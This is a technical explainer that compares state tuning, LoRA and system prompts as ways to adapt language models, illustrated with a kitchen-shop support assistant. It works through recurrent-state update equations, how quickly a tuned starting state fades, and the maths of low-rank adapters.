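# State Tuning, LoRA and System Prompts as Ways to Shape Language-Model Behaviour

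## Three ways to make a language model behave differently

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies and researchers seldom build one from scratch for a particular job. Instead, they change how an existing model behaves, and three ways to do this are state tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and system prompts. A system prompt consists of instructions the deployer places before the user's text. LoRA trains a small addition to the numbers that make up the model. State tuning trains the internal memory that certain models start from, without changing the rest of the model.

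A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Qwen3.5-9B, openly released by Alibaba's Qwen team, has a list of about 248,000 tokens, according to its model card. To produce text, the model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, passes the vectors through 32 layers, and computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The weights are the numbers that the layers use in these calculations, and Qwen3.5-9B has about nine billion of them. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The context is the text the model is processing at a given moment: the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own replies so far. The context window is the most text the model can take in, which for Qwen3.5-9B is 262,144 tokens unless the deployer extends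 it.

The probabilities therefore depend on the weights, the context and, in models with a recurrent memory, the memory's starting value. A system prompt changes the context, LoRA changes the weights, and state tuning changes the memory's starting value.

### Attention and recurrence

What should follow a token depends on the tokens before it, so a model needs a way to carry information forward from them. Current models do this with attention, recurrence, or both.

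An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process token $t$, the layer compares its query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token up to and including $t$, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those shares. Leaving out a scaling constant,

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j)}.$$

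The model reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens for every later token, so the software stores them in the KV cache, with one entry per token in each attention layer. If a customer typed an order number three thousand tokens ago, the entries for its digits are still there, and a query that matches their keys can retrieve them. However, the model compares each new token with every token so far, so the thousandth token requires a thousand comparisons, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this growth in computation as the reason for the renewed interest in recurrent designs.

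A recurrent layer stores a single block of numbers, the recurrent state, instead of an entry for each token. The state stays the same size however long the text becomes, so memory use and time per token are constant. For each new token, the layer scales down or partly erases the state's existing contents, adds information from the token, and computes its output from the result. The wiki of the RWKV project, which develops recurrent language models, compares the state to a person's "mental state", the key information someone keeps in mind while thinking and revises as the subject changes. The comparison is loose, but it conveys that the state is a running summary of the text.

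This difference matters when operators want to reuse the stored results of text that a model has already processed, which *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses. With attention, the software can go back to any earlier point in the text because the entries up to that point are still stored separately. A recurrent layer overwrites its state as it processes text, so to go back, the operator needs a copy saved at that point or has to recompute the state from the inputs.

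The state's fixed size also limits what it can hold. Peng and colleagues explain that if a layer only adds to its state, the contributions mix, and a lookup under one key returns a blend of several values. Decaying the whole state makes room, but it cannot remove only the content stored under one key. RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, therefore use versions of the delta rule, an update that removes some of the old value under a key as it writes the new one. This helps, but the state is still finite, so the customer's order number may be lost after three thousand tokens of other conversation.

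State tuning trains the values that a recurrent layer's state holds before the first token, while all the weights stay frozen. By default, these values are all zero. The state has its full size from the start, unlike an attention layer's cache, which begins empty.

A pure Transformer carries information between tokens by attention alone, so it has no such block of zeros to replace. *S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) describes the recurrent state as an adaptation site that pure Transformers lack. The nearest equivalent for a Transformer is prefix tuning, which trains vectors that act as invisible tokens before the text. These vectors occupy entries in the cache, and later tokens attend to them as they would to real tokens.

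### Which models have a state to tune

RWKV-7 is recurrent throughout. In 2025, Peng and colleagues released four general-purpose versions with 0.19 to 2.9 billion parameters ("parameters" and "weights" mean the same thing here). These models are small compared with commercial systems.

Larger models with a recurrent state are mostly hybrids, which combine recurrent and attention layers to get the strengths of both. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) summarises earlier results in which hybrids handled long texts better than attention-only models and recalled specific content better than purely recurrent ones. The survey *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025) divides hybrids into striped hybrids, which alternate recurrent and attention layers, and fusion hybrids, which run both side by side on the same input and combine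 their outputs.

Qwen3.5 is a striped hybrid that repeats three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer throughout the stack. The pattern holds from the small versions up to one with 397 billion parameters, as Qwen's card for that model shows. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a fusion hybrid of the same name. Each of its layers contains both an attention branch and a branch of Mamba-2, another recurrent design. The Falcon team reports that a relatively small share of attention was enough for good performance.

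The table lists these models alongside Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pure Transformer that *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) uses as a control. The layer counts for the two smallest Qwen models and for Falcon-H1 come from that paper, and the others come from Qwen's model cards.

| Model | Arrangement | Layers with a recurrent state | Layers with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
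| RWKV-7 | recurrent only | all | none |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | alternating | 18 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | alternating | 24 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | alternating | 45 | 15 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | side by side | 32 | the same 32 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | attention only | none | 24 |

Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 come from the same developer, but only Qwen3.5 has a state to tune, so a model's brand is not enough to tell whether it has one. The list of hybrids is growing. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on OLMo-Hybrid-7B, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents a suite of five small open models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, as hybrids.

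In a hybrid model, a tuned state acts directly on only the recurrent layers. The attention layers still start with an empty cache, and the tuned state affects them through the vectors that the recurrent layers pass up the stack. A system prompt fills cache entries in the attention layers and updates the state in the recurrent ones. LoRA can in principle attach to the weight matrices of either kind of layer, and the person training the model chooses which.

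### A support assistant

Suppose a shop that sells kitchen appliances wants a model to answer its customers. The shop has four requirements:

- a style: the assistant writes in a formal register;
- a disposition: it says so when it is unsure, and does not guess;
- a rule: it always quotes prices with tax;
- a fact: the telephone line closes at 18:00.

At 17:40 a customer writes, in lower case and without a greeting, to ask what the small kettle costs, whether it will work in Norway, and whether there is still time to phone. The catalogue lists the kettle at €40 before 20 per cent tax, and neither the catalogue nor the conversation mentions Norway. A reply that meets all four requirements is polite and written in complete sentences, gives the price as €48, says that the assistant cannot confirm whether the kettle works with Norwegian sockets, and tells the customer that the phone line is open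 for another twenty minutes.

The assistant could fail at any one of these and succeed at the others, and some failures would be easier for the shop to notice. Formality shows in almost every sentence, so the shop can check it from a few replies. The tax rule applies only when a price comes up, but then the reply is either right or wrong. The closing time has to come from the shop, because nothing the model learned about shops in general makes 18:00 more likely than 17:30, and even a slightly wrong time would mislead customers.

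The disposition is the hardest to specify. In this report, a disposition is a general tendency that shows across many topics. The shop cannot list in advance the questions on which its assistant should admit uncertainty, which could concern anything from Norwegian sockets to dishwasher salt. A model that hedges only about the sockets has not acquired the tendency, and neither has one that hedges about everything, including the price of the kettle. The model should assert what it has grounds for and admit uncertainty where it would otherwise make something up. The shop can write "say when you are unsure" in a system prompt, where it looks like a rule, but the model must judge when the instruction applies, because no word in the customer's message signals this.

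These labels are a convenience, and the boundaries between them are open to dispute. *From Style to Facts* (2025), a large study of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on Google's Gemini 1.5, rejects what it calls the conventional wisdom that fine-tuning works well for styles and tasks but badly for new facts. It looks for more specific factors that decide when fine-tuning succeeds. The shop's four requirements are still worth keeping separate, because evidence that a method can instil one of them doesn't show that it can instil the other three.

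### The argument for state tuning

The case for preferring a tuned state to the other two methods rests on four premises:

1. A system prompt occupies context on every call.
2. LoRA needs a training run for each behaviour.
3. Later text easily overrides rules that the model receives at run time.
4. A tuned state can carry a disposition without these costs.

If all four hold, a shop that uses a model with a recurrent state and wants its assistant to admit uncertainty should tune the state.

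A model's weights retain nothing from one conversation to the next, so the shop has to supply its four instructions again before the customer's first message in each new conversation. The attention layers then hold entries for those instructions until the conversation ends. Four sentences take up little of the context window, but prompts tend to grow as a deployer adds the returns policy, exceptions for certain products and sample replies, all of which share the window with the customer's messages.

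LoRA changes behaviour through training and adds nothing to the context. RWKV's *LoRA Fine-Tuning Tutorial* describes it as adjusting part of the model for a specific task while leaving most of the original parameters unchanged. More exactly, it trains two thin matrices whose product the software adds to a frozen weight matrix. The set of trained matrices for one behaviour is called an adapter. To make one, someone at the shop has to collect examples of the desired replies, find a suitable graphics card and run the training. If the line starts closing at 17:00, an adapter trained on the old closing time still makes the model more likely to say 18:00 until somebody trains it again. RWKV's *Fine-tuning* page steers newcomers away from this route at first, advising that adjusting the prompt is much easier and in many cases achieves what people want.

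The premise about overriding rests on the fact that the system prompt and the customer's messages reach the model in one sequence of tokens. A customer who writes "drop the formal tone and just give me the price before tax" adds instructions that compete with the shop's. In this report, an override is later text that makes the model abandon a behaviour the deployer wanted. Drift is the gradual weakening of a behaviour over a long conversation when nobody has asked for a change. *From Style to Facts* describes fine-tuning as more reliable than prompting, which fits the premise, but this is part of the paper's opening description of the field, not one of its findings.

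Most of the support for the last premise comes from advocates of state tuning. The RWKV wiki calls the method equivalent to "the most efficient prompt tuning" and recommends it for alignment (fitting a model's answers to what people want) because, it says, tuned states transfer well. A user can load a state file as a plug-in to an unchanged base model. *State-offset Tuning* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) observes that prompt tuning and prefix tuning perform poorly on state space models, the family of recurrent designs that includes Mamba, and offers methods that act on the state as a better alternative. Young stresses how little the method changes at run time. The trained values enter once, before the first token, and the model then runs exactly as it otherwise would. Switching to another task means loading another file. *State Tuning* (Liu, Li and Lin, 2025) uses the same name for a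 broader approach on RWKV-7, which it presents as a way to improve a model's performance at the time of use.

The fourth premise combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others. They are that a starting state can hold a tendency such as admitting uncertainty, that the state takes no room in the context, that adding a new behaviour takes less work than making a new adapter, and that a customer's later messages do not undo the behaviour. The advocates' examples are more relevant to some of these claims than to others. The state files that the RWKV project has published mostly set a manner of writing, such as chatty replies with emoji, doggerel or classical Chinese, and Young trained and tested states on programming, mathematics and database queries.

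## State tuning: training the memory a model starts with

The idea of training a recurrent network's starting state is older than large language models. According to Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier (2025), in *Personalizable Long-Context Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV*, researchers have known since the 1990s that setting this state to zeros, as is usual, can be a poor choice. Their sources include 1995 work by Forcada and Carrasco on networks that infer the rules of simple formal languages, and a 2002 study of precise timing by Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber. In 2017 Mohajerin and Waslander gave a reason why training the state helps. A zero state corresponds to a system that has already settled, so a trained state helps the network model the initial period before the system settles.

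In Qwen3.5-4B, one Gated DeltaNet layer has a state of 32 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, or 524,288 numbers in total. In Mamba-1, the first version of Mamba, the state has only 16 numbers per channel, and they evolve independently. Young suggests that earlier work found starting-state tuning weaker than LoRA on Mamba-1 because 16 independent numbers cannot record how features relate, as a full matrix can. This is a hypothesis, since the models in the two sets of experiments also differ in size, training data and the presence of attention layers.

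### The procedure

Young's version works as follows:

1. For each recurrent layer, create an array of numbers with the same shape as the layer's state, and fill it with zeros. For the 24 recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-4B, this comes to 12.6 million numbers, or 0.3 per cent of the model's size.
2. Freeze all the weights.
3. Take a training example, made up of a prompt and the completion the model should give. Load the arrays as the starting states and run the model over the example.
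4. Compute the loss on the completion, work out how a small change to each number in the arrays would alter it, and adjust the numbers to reduce it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 (Young's runs took 20 steps), then save the arrays to a file.
6. To use the behaviour, load the file into the recurrent layers before the first token of a conversation.

Because the arrays begin at zero, training begins from the model's ordinary behaviour. With $N$ examples, prompts $x_i$ and completions $y_i$, the quantity to minimise is

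$$\mathcal L(S_0)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}\big(y_i,\,f_\theta(x_i;\,c\,S_0)\big)+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\lVert S_0^{(\ell)}\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with its frozen weights $\theta$, and $S_0^{(\ell)}$ is the array for layer $\ell$. The cross-entropy, CE, is low when the model gives high probability to each token of the desired completion. The second term penalises large entries in the arrays. The constant $c$ scales the arrays before they enter the model. Young had to choose it separately for each architecture, using 0.07 for Qwen3.5 and 0.65 for Falcon-H1.

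For the kitchen shop, the prompt in each example would be a customer's message and the completion a reply the shop approves of. The loss covers only the completion tokens. If it included the prompt tokens, training would also push the model towards writing like the shop's customers, in lower case and without greetings.

RWKV's *State Tuning Tutorial* gives the same outline and adds two recommendations. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, should start at 0.01, a hundred times the highest rate it recommends for other kinds of fine-tuning. The training texts should be as short as possible, with 512 tokens as a starting point. The tutorial doesn't explain either recommendation. A plausible reason for the high learning rate is that the entries start at zero and have to become large enough to matter beside what the tokens write into the state. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier used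 a higher rate, 0.05, and three runs on different splits of their data gave statistically indistinguishable results.

The model's architecture fixes how many numbers a tuned state contains. The music model of Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier has 12 layers, each with six matrices of 64 by 64, so a tuned state for it always has 294,912 entries. With LoRA, whoever trains the adapter can choose its size. A state file also works only with the model that produced it, because its numbers have meaning only in combination with the keys and queries that this model's weights compute.

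### How each token changes the state

A state matrix $S$ works as a memory of keys and values. A layer stores a value $v$ under a key $k$ by adding $vk^\top$ to the matrix, and reads the memory by multiplying the matrix by a query $q$. If $S$ holds only that one entry, the result is $v(k\cdot q)$, which equals $v$ when $q$ and $k$ are the same unit vector and zero when they are at right angles.

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, define the update that Qwen3.5 uses in its recurrent layers:

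$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big)+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t q_t .$$

The layer computes $k_t$, $v_t$, $q_t$ and the two numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. The update has three parts:

- **Decay.** The factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything already in the state. Near 0 it clears the memory, and near 1 it leaves it alone.
- **Erase.** The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is whatever the state currently returns for the key $k_t$. The bracket removes a share $\beta_t$ of it and leaves content under unrelated keys as it was.
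- **Write.** The last term adds the new value under the same key, with the same strength $\beta_t$.

Suppose there is no decay, the state returns 10 for some key of length one, and a token arrives with the same key, the value 20 and $\beta_t=0.9$. The state then returns $0.1\times10+0.9\times20=19$. An update that only adds would return $10+0.9\times20=28$, because it removes none of the old value.

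Yang and colleagues compared Gated DeltaNet with Mamba-2, which has decay but no erasure, and an older design called DeltaNet, which has erasure but no decay. They tested all three at 1.3 billion parameters on retrieving an item hidden in a long text. On the simplest test, recall of a pass-key, Mamba-2 fell from 99.2 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 30.4 per cent at 8,000, while DeltaNet stayed near 98 and Gated DeltaNet ended at 91.8. When the item was a number hidden in 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 18.6 per cent, against 56.2 for Mamba-2 and 92.2 for Gated DeltaNet. A layer without decay keeps early content when little else competes for space in its memory, but loses it when there is more competition. A tuned state is the earliest content, so its survival also depends on how the layer clears its memory and how much later content competes for the space.

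RWKV-7 has the same three parts with finer control. In the notation above, the update that Liu and colleagues give in their *State Tuning* paper is

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\big(\mathrm{diag}(w_t)-k_t(a_t\odot k_t)^\top\big)+v_t k_t^\top ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The single decay $\alpha_t$ has become a vector $w_t$ with a separate rate for each channel, so one part of the memory can fade while another persists. The strength of erasure is likewise a vector, $a_t$, and the write term doesn't share it, so how much a token erases no longer determines how much it writes.

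### Virtual tokens can only set the starting state

Before anyone tuned the states of these models directly, the obvious approach was to borrow prefix tuning from Transformers and train virtual tokens to go before the text. Kang and colleagues show why this can achieve no more than a trained starting state. They use S4, an early state space model, in which one input number $x_t$ per channel updates a state vector $h_t$ of $H$ numbers:

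$$h_t=\bar A h_{t-1}+\bar B x_t,\qquad y_t=C h_t .$$

Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives the state in terms of the starting state and the inputs:

$$h_t=\bar A^{\,t}h_0+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\bar A^{\,t-i}\bar B x_i .$$

Now start from zero and place $V$ virtual tokens, $x_{-V+1},\dots,x_0$, before the text. The new state $\hat h_t$ is the old one plus whatever the virtual tokens have left behind:

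$$\hat h_t=h_t+\bar A^{\,t}\underbrace{\sum_{i=0}^{V-1}\bar A^{\,i}\bar B x_{-i}}_{h_{\text{prefix}}} .$$

The virtual tokens affect later tokens only through $h_{\text{prefix}}$, which takes the place of $h_0$. Starting the model from $h_0=h_{\text{prefix}}$ therefore has the same effect on every later token as the whole prefix, so a starting state can do anything a prefix can.

A short prefix cannot produce every state that state tuning can. Each virtual token supplies one free number per channel, so ten tokens can reach at most a ten-dimensional set of states in a channel whose state has 16 numbers. Gated DeltaNet has a similar limit. Each token writes a rank-one matrix $v k^\top$, and neither decay nor erasure can raise the state's rank. Ten virtual tokens therefore leave each 128-by-128 matrix with rank at most ten, while training can give a starting matrix any rank up to 128.

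A purely recurrent model, whether linear or not, computes its next state from the current state and the next token, so earlier tokens can affect later ones only through the state. In this sense, RWKV's comparison with prompt tuning holds. Someone can run a system prompt through the model, save the resulting state, and load it in place of the prompt from then on, so at least one starting state has the same effect as the prompt.

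In real models, the guarantee that a starting state can match any prompt has two qualifications. First, a Mamba block keeps a second, smaller memory for a short convolution over recent tokens (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*). A prefix fills that memory too, but the effect is confined to the first few tokens. The second qualification is more serious for the shop. In a hybrid, a system prompt also fills the attention layers' caches, so the model can look up the prompt word for word when it processes later tokens. A starting state can't put those entries there, so the guarantee no longer holds.

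The derivation also doesn't guarantee that training will find the better state, even though a starting state can represent more than a prefix. Kang and colleagues trained both on Mamba models. On Spider, a benchmark of questions that the model must translate into database queries, the starting state scored 51.8 per cent and the prefix 39.7. On dialogue summaries, the prefix scored slightly higher on a measure of word overlap, 50.6 to 50.0. On a small Mamba-2 model that had to turn structured data into sentences, the prefix led by more, 69.2 to 65.3. The comparison isn't quite even, because the prefixes had several times as many trained parameters, and each experiment was run only once.

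### How fast a starting state fades

In the S4 equation, $\bar A^{\,t}$ multiplies the starting state, and in a trained model this factor usually shrinks as $t$ grows. Gated DeltaNet behaves in the same way. Write $G_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)$ for what token $t$ does to the existing memory. After $T$ tokens,

$$S_T=S_0\,G_1G_2\cdots G_T+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\beta_i v_i k_i^\top G_{i+1}\cdots G_T .$$

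The first term is all that remains of the starting state itself, and the sum is what the text has written. With keys of length one, the erasing part of $G_t$ can shrink the memory but never enlarge it, so the first term is at most $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_T$ times its original size. If the decay had the same value at every token, this upper limit would be:

| Decay per token | After 100 tokens | After 500 tokens | After 3,000 tokens |
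|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

If the starting state is multiplied by 0.99 at each token, it halves about every 69 tokens, and little of it is left after a page of text. With a factor of 0.999, it halves about every 690 tokens, so much of the tuned state is still present at the end of the page.

Erasure adds to this loss. When a token's key matches a key under which the starting state stores content, the layer removes a further share $\beta_t$ of that content. Even without decay, three such tokens at $\beta_t=0.5$ leave an eighth of it. A customer's messages therefore affect which parts of a tuned state last, which is one way later text could undo the tuned behaviour.

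In real layers, the decay rate varies with the token and differs across the 32 matrices in each layer, so a tuned state would last longest if training placed its content where decay is slow. Whether training does so presumably depends on the length of the examples. The gradient from a late token's loss must pass back through all the gates in between to reach the starting state, so short examples are easier to learn from, which may be why RWKV recommends them. But training on 512-token examples doesn't reward content for lasting 3,000 tokens.

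### The first character

Young tested how long the tuned state's influence lasts in Qwen3.5-4B. The test ran the model over the same prompts twice, once from the tuned state and once from zeros, and compared the next-token probabilities at each position using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Young reports the influence as a ratio that fell roughly exponentially through the prompt, reaching 0.03 per cent by the last token.

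Although the starting state had so little influence left, the tuned model solved many more programming problems than the untuned model. In one run, 27 held-out problems went from failure to success, and in 23 of them the new answer differed from the old one at the first character. The other four diverged at characters 16, 28, 32 and 36, all within the first tenth of the answer.

Young offers one explanation for both findings. As the model reads the prompt, the recurrence turns the starting state into a slight but consistent bias in one direction. The bias is just large enough to change the first token the model writes. Each later token builds on the ones before it, so the model ends up writing a different solution. Young calls this trajectory steering, or a "launch vector" effect. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier similarly describe state tuning as a bias on the model's path through its internal representations.

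The account is coherent, but it requires many of the untuned model's failures to begin with a near-tie between two candidate tokens, which Young doesn't demonstrate. The software picks the first token of the answer from the probabilities at the last prompt token. If the tuned and untuned probabilities are nearly the same there, the top choice can change only where two candidates were already almost tied. Suppose the divergence were 0.0003 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, no token's probability could then differ by more than about 1.2 percentage points, and the gap between two candidates could change by no more than about 2.4. The untuned model failed roughly 43 of the 84 held-out problems, so for 23 of them to change at the first character, more than half of the failures would have had to begin with a near-tie.

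This may be because the prompts all have the same format, so the main candidates might be the same two openings on every problem, such as going straight into code or starting with a remark. The tuned state would then produce most of the gain by favouring one of them. This could be tested by giving the untuned model the tuned model's first token and letting it continue alone. If it then solved the problems, the state would have contributed little beyond the opening. If it failed, the state must still matter later on. Young's analysis doesn't include this test. It also doesn't include the equivalent count for LoRA, or for answers that changed without becoming correct, so early divergence may be common to any method that alters the model's output.

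The persistence test measures more than the decay equation describes. The equation follows one layer's starting state through that layer's own memory. In the full model, the starting state also alters the layer's output for the first prompt tokens, which changes what the layers above write into their states and caches. The test compares probabilities, which reflect both the direct and indirect effects. One of Young's side experiments suggests that the indirect effects matter. Tuning only the first eight recurrent layers, which feed everything above them, raised the score by 23.8 points in a single run, compared with 13.1 for the last eight and 22.6 for all 24.

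Young offers two more observations in support of steering. The first is that tuning brought no gain on Spider, which Young attributes to database queries nearly all beginning alike, leaving little for a starting state to steer. However, the starting states that Kang and colleagues trained on Spider's own examples scored well above the prefix, so uniform openings can't be an obstacle in general. The second is that the scaling constant $c$ had to be about ten times larger on Falcon-H1 than on Qwen3.5, which Young attributes to the way the two designs forget. But Qwen3.5 uses erasure as well as decay, so if forgetting alone set the scale, one would expect Qwen3.5 to need the larger starting state, unless its decay is much gentler. Young acknowledges that the experiments don't isolate which part of the update is responsible.

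Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier go further and claim that a tuned state only draws out what the model has already learned. This fits their use of it, adapting a model trained on about a million music files to the melodies of a small set of songs. But as a general claim it conflicts with the prefix result. A purely recurrent model that has just read "the telephone line closes at 18:00" holds that fact only in its state. So there is a starting state that contains the fact, even though the model didn't learn it when its weights were trained. This doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a state from examples, or that the fact would survive a long conversation.

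### State-offset tuning

Kang and colleagues designed state-offset tuning to remove the fading. For Mamba, let $\hat y_t$ be the adapted output, $y_t$ the ordinary one, and $h'$ the trained vector. A trained starting state gives

$$\hat y_t=y_t+C_t\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bar A_i\Big)h',$$

and state-offset tuning simply drops the product:

$$\hat y_t=y_t+C_t h' .$$

The layer now adds the same correction each time it reads the state, whether at token 5 or token 5,000. It never writes the correction back into the state, because repeated additions would accumulate and, with a decay of 0.99, approach a hundred times the intended size. Keeping the correction separate also means that later tokens can't erase it, although what they write to the state can still outweigh it.

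A version with fewer trained parameters adds a trained constant $y'$ to the output instead. In S4 the two versions are equivalent, because $C$ never changes. In Mamba, $C_t$ depends on the token, so an offset inside the state can affect different tokens differently, while a constant added to the output can't. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, the state offset accounted for 0.23 per cent of the model's parameters and the constant for 0.01 per cent. For Mamba-2, whose states are larger, Kang and colleagues also built the offset from two thin matrices, as LoRA does.

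Kang and colleagues also describe a prompt version of the method. A virtual token's influence fades as more text follows it, whether it was placed at the beginning or the end. Keeping that influence constant would mean moving it back to the end after every new token. They call this iterative suffix-tuning and show that, in a state space model, it is equivalent to the offset. The offset therefore renews its influence at every token, whereas a starting state is set only once, like a briefing given to the shop assistant in the morning.

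The drawback of an offset is that it adds computation in every recurrent layer at every token, whereas a starting state adds none after the first token.

Using an offset instead of a starting state has brought modest gains so far. In Young's ten paired runs of the programming test on Qwen3.5-4B, the offset gained 27.1 points and the starting state gained 23.5. Kang and colleagues found a similar advantage on Spider with Mamba, 57.4 per cent to 51.8, but on dialogue summaries with Mamba-2 the basic offset did slightly worse than the starting state. These tasks all consist of one prompt and one answer. Neither set of experiments covers long conversations, where the case for an offset is strongest because the starting state has thousands of tokens over which to fade.

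### Related methods and confusing names

Several other techniques act on a model's internal values, and some have nearly the same name.

| Method | What it changes | Where the values come from | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tuning | starting state of recurrent layers | training | once, before the first token |
| State-offset tuning | what a layer reads from its state | training | at every token |
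| Prefix tuning in a Transformer | extra entries in the KV cache | training | whenever a later token attends to them |
| Activation steering | vectors passing between layers | averages over contrasting examples | at every token |
| State steering | recurrent state during a conversation | averages over contrasting examples | once, just before the reply |
| "State-based fine-tuning" | activations inside the network | training | at every token |

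In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models*, Galim, Kang and colleagues (2024) write prefix tuning in a Transformer as $\tilde K=[P^K;K]$ and $\tilde V=[P^V;V]$, with the trained vectors $P^K$ and $P^V$ in front of each attention layer's keys and values. No gate shrinks these entries as the text grows. Attention is divided among all entries, so their weight can fall in a long conversation, but a query that closely matches one of them can still retrieve it after thousands of tokens. To adapt the method to Mamba, which has no such keys and values, Galim and colleagues prepended trained tokens to each layer's input and discarded the outputs at those positions. The fading described above does apply to these tokens in Mamba.

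Activation steering involves no gradient descent. Paulo and colleagues took pairs of prompts, one in which the model's answer showed a behaviour and one in which it showed the opposite, averaged the internal vectors for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a multiple of the difference while the model runs makes the behaviour more or less likely. They applied this to Mamba and to RWKV-v5, an earlier RWKV model, and then did the same with the recurrent state, which they call state steering. In one example, the prompt asked for a story about dogs. They subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French" and added half the difference at the last token before the reply, and RWKV-v5 wrote the story in French. Since the change is added right before the answer, the model doesn't have to carry it through the prompt, as it does with a tuned starting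 state. The effects on broader behaviours were smaller. Steering Mamba through the vectors between its layers changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, and had almost no effect on some behaviours, such as sycophancy.

*From Weight-Based to State-Based Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Lianhai and colleagues, 2025) uses "state" in a different sense, to mean the activations that any neural network computes between input and output. Their method adds trained perturbations to those activations, mainly to save memory during training, and they treat LoRA as a special case. They tested it on LLaMA and other Transformers, which have no recurrent state.

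The overlap with the *State Tuning* paper on RWKV-7 is the most confusing, because the paper covers four methods and this section describes only the first. The second enlarges the state by replacing each vector in the update with its similarities to a set of reference vectors. The third also trains a matrix that makes those similarities less redundant. The fourth changes the state while the model is answering. At each token, a 70-billion-parameter language model supplies a line of reasoning, and the software takes several gradient steps to bring the RWKV state into agreement with it before continuing. A tuned starting state is attractive because it takes little computation to run. The other three methods lack this advantage, because the second and third alter the computation at every token and the fourth needs a much larger model throughout.

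Liu and colleagues report large gains for all four, but their figures can't serve as evidence. According to a footnote to the results, the benchmarking is still under way and only the untuned model's scores are valid. Consistent with this, the scores for ordinary state tuning on all four benchmarks are the untuned scores multiplied by 1.1: 69.1 becomes 76.0, 78.0 becomes 85.8, 70.0 becomes 77.0 and 53.0 becomes 58.3.

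## LoRA: training a small change to the weights

A tuned state fades as the model processes later tokens, which overwrite it. LoRA avoids this by changing the weights, which the model reuses at every token. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as an alternative to full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the model, that uses fewer resources. Its main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. One copy takes up 350 gigabytes, so a company that fully fine-tuned it for a hundred tasks would need 35 terabytes of storage. With a hundred LoRA adapters, it would need one copy of the model and about 4 gigabytes more.

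### The update

Most of a model's weights belong to matrices. A layer multiplies an incoming vector $x$ by a matrix $W_0$ and passes on the result. With LoRA, $W_0$ stays frozen, and the layer adds the product of two smaller trained matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx .$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. The person training the adapter chooses the rank $r$, which is usually small, and the constant $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the addition.

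A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ each have $16\times4{,}096=65{,}536$ numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8 per cent of the original count. Doubling the rank doubles the number of values that training adjusts.

To see what the rank limits, write the product as a sum over the rows $a_i^\top$ of $A$ and the columns $b_i$ of $B$:

$$BA=\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top .$$

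Each term measures how far the incoming vector points in the direction $a_i$ and adds that much of $b_i$ to the output. A rank-16 adapter can respond to only 16 features of the input, and its output is a mixture of 16 fixed vectors. An unrestricted change to the matrix could use 4,096 of each. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs only a few such directions, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

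Each term $b_i a_i^\top$ has the same form as an entry $vk^\top$ in a recurrent state, with $a_i$ as the key and $b_i$ as the value. Unlike those entries, $A$ and $B$ stay fixed once training ends.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product is then zero, so the model begins with its ordinary behaviour. Zeros in both matrices would also leave the model unchanged, but training could never get going. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the combined matrix, the gradients for the two small matrices are

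$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,GA^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top G .$$

The gradient for each of LoRA's two matrices, $A$ and $B$, contains the other matrix as a factor, so if both started at zero, both gradients would be zero. With a random $A$ and a zero $B$, the first training step changes only $B$, and $A$ can change from the second step.

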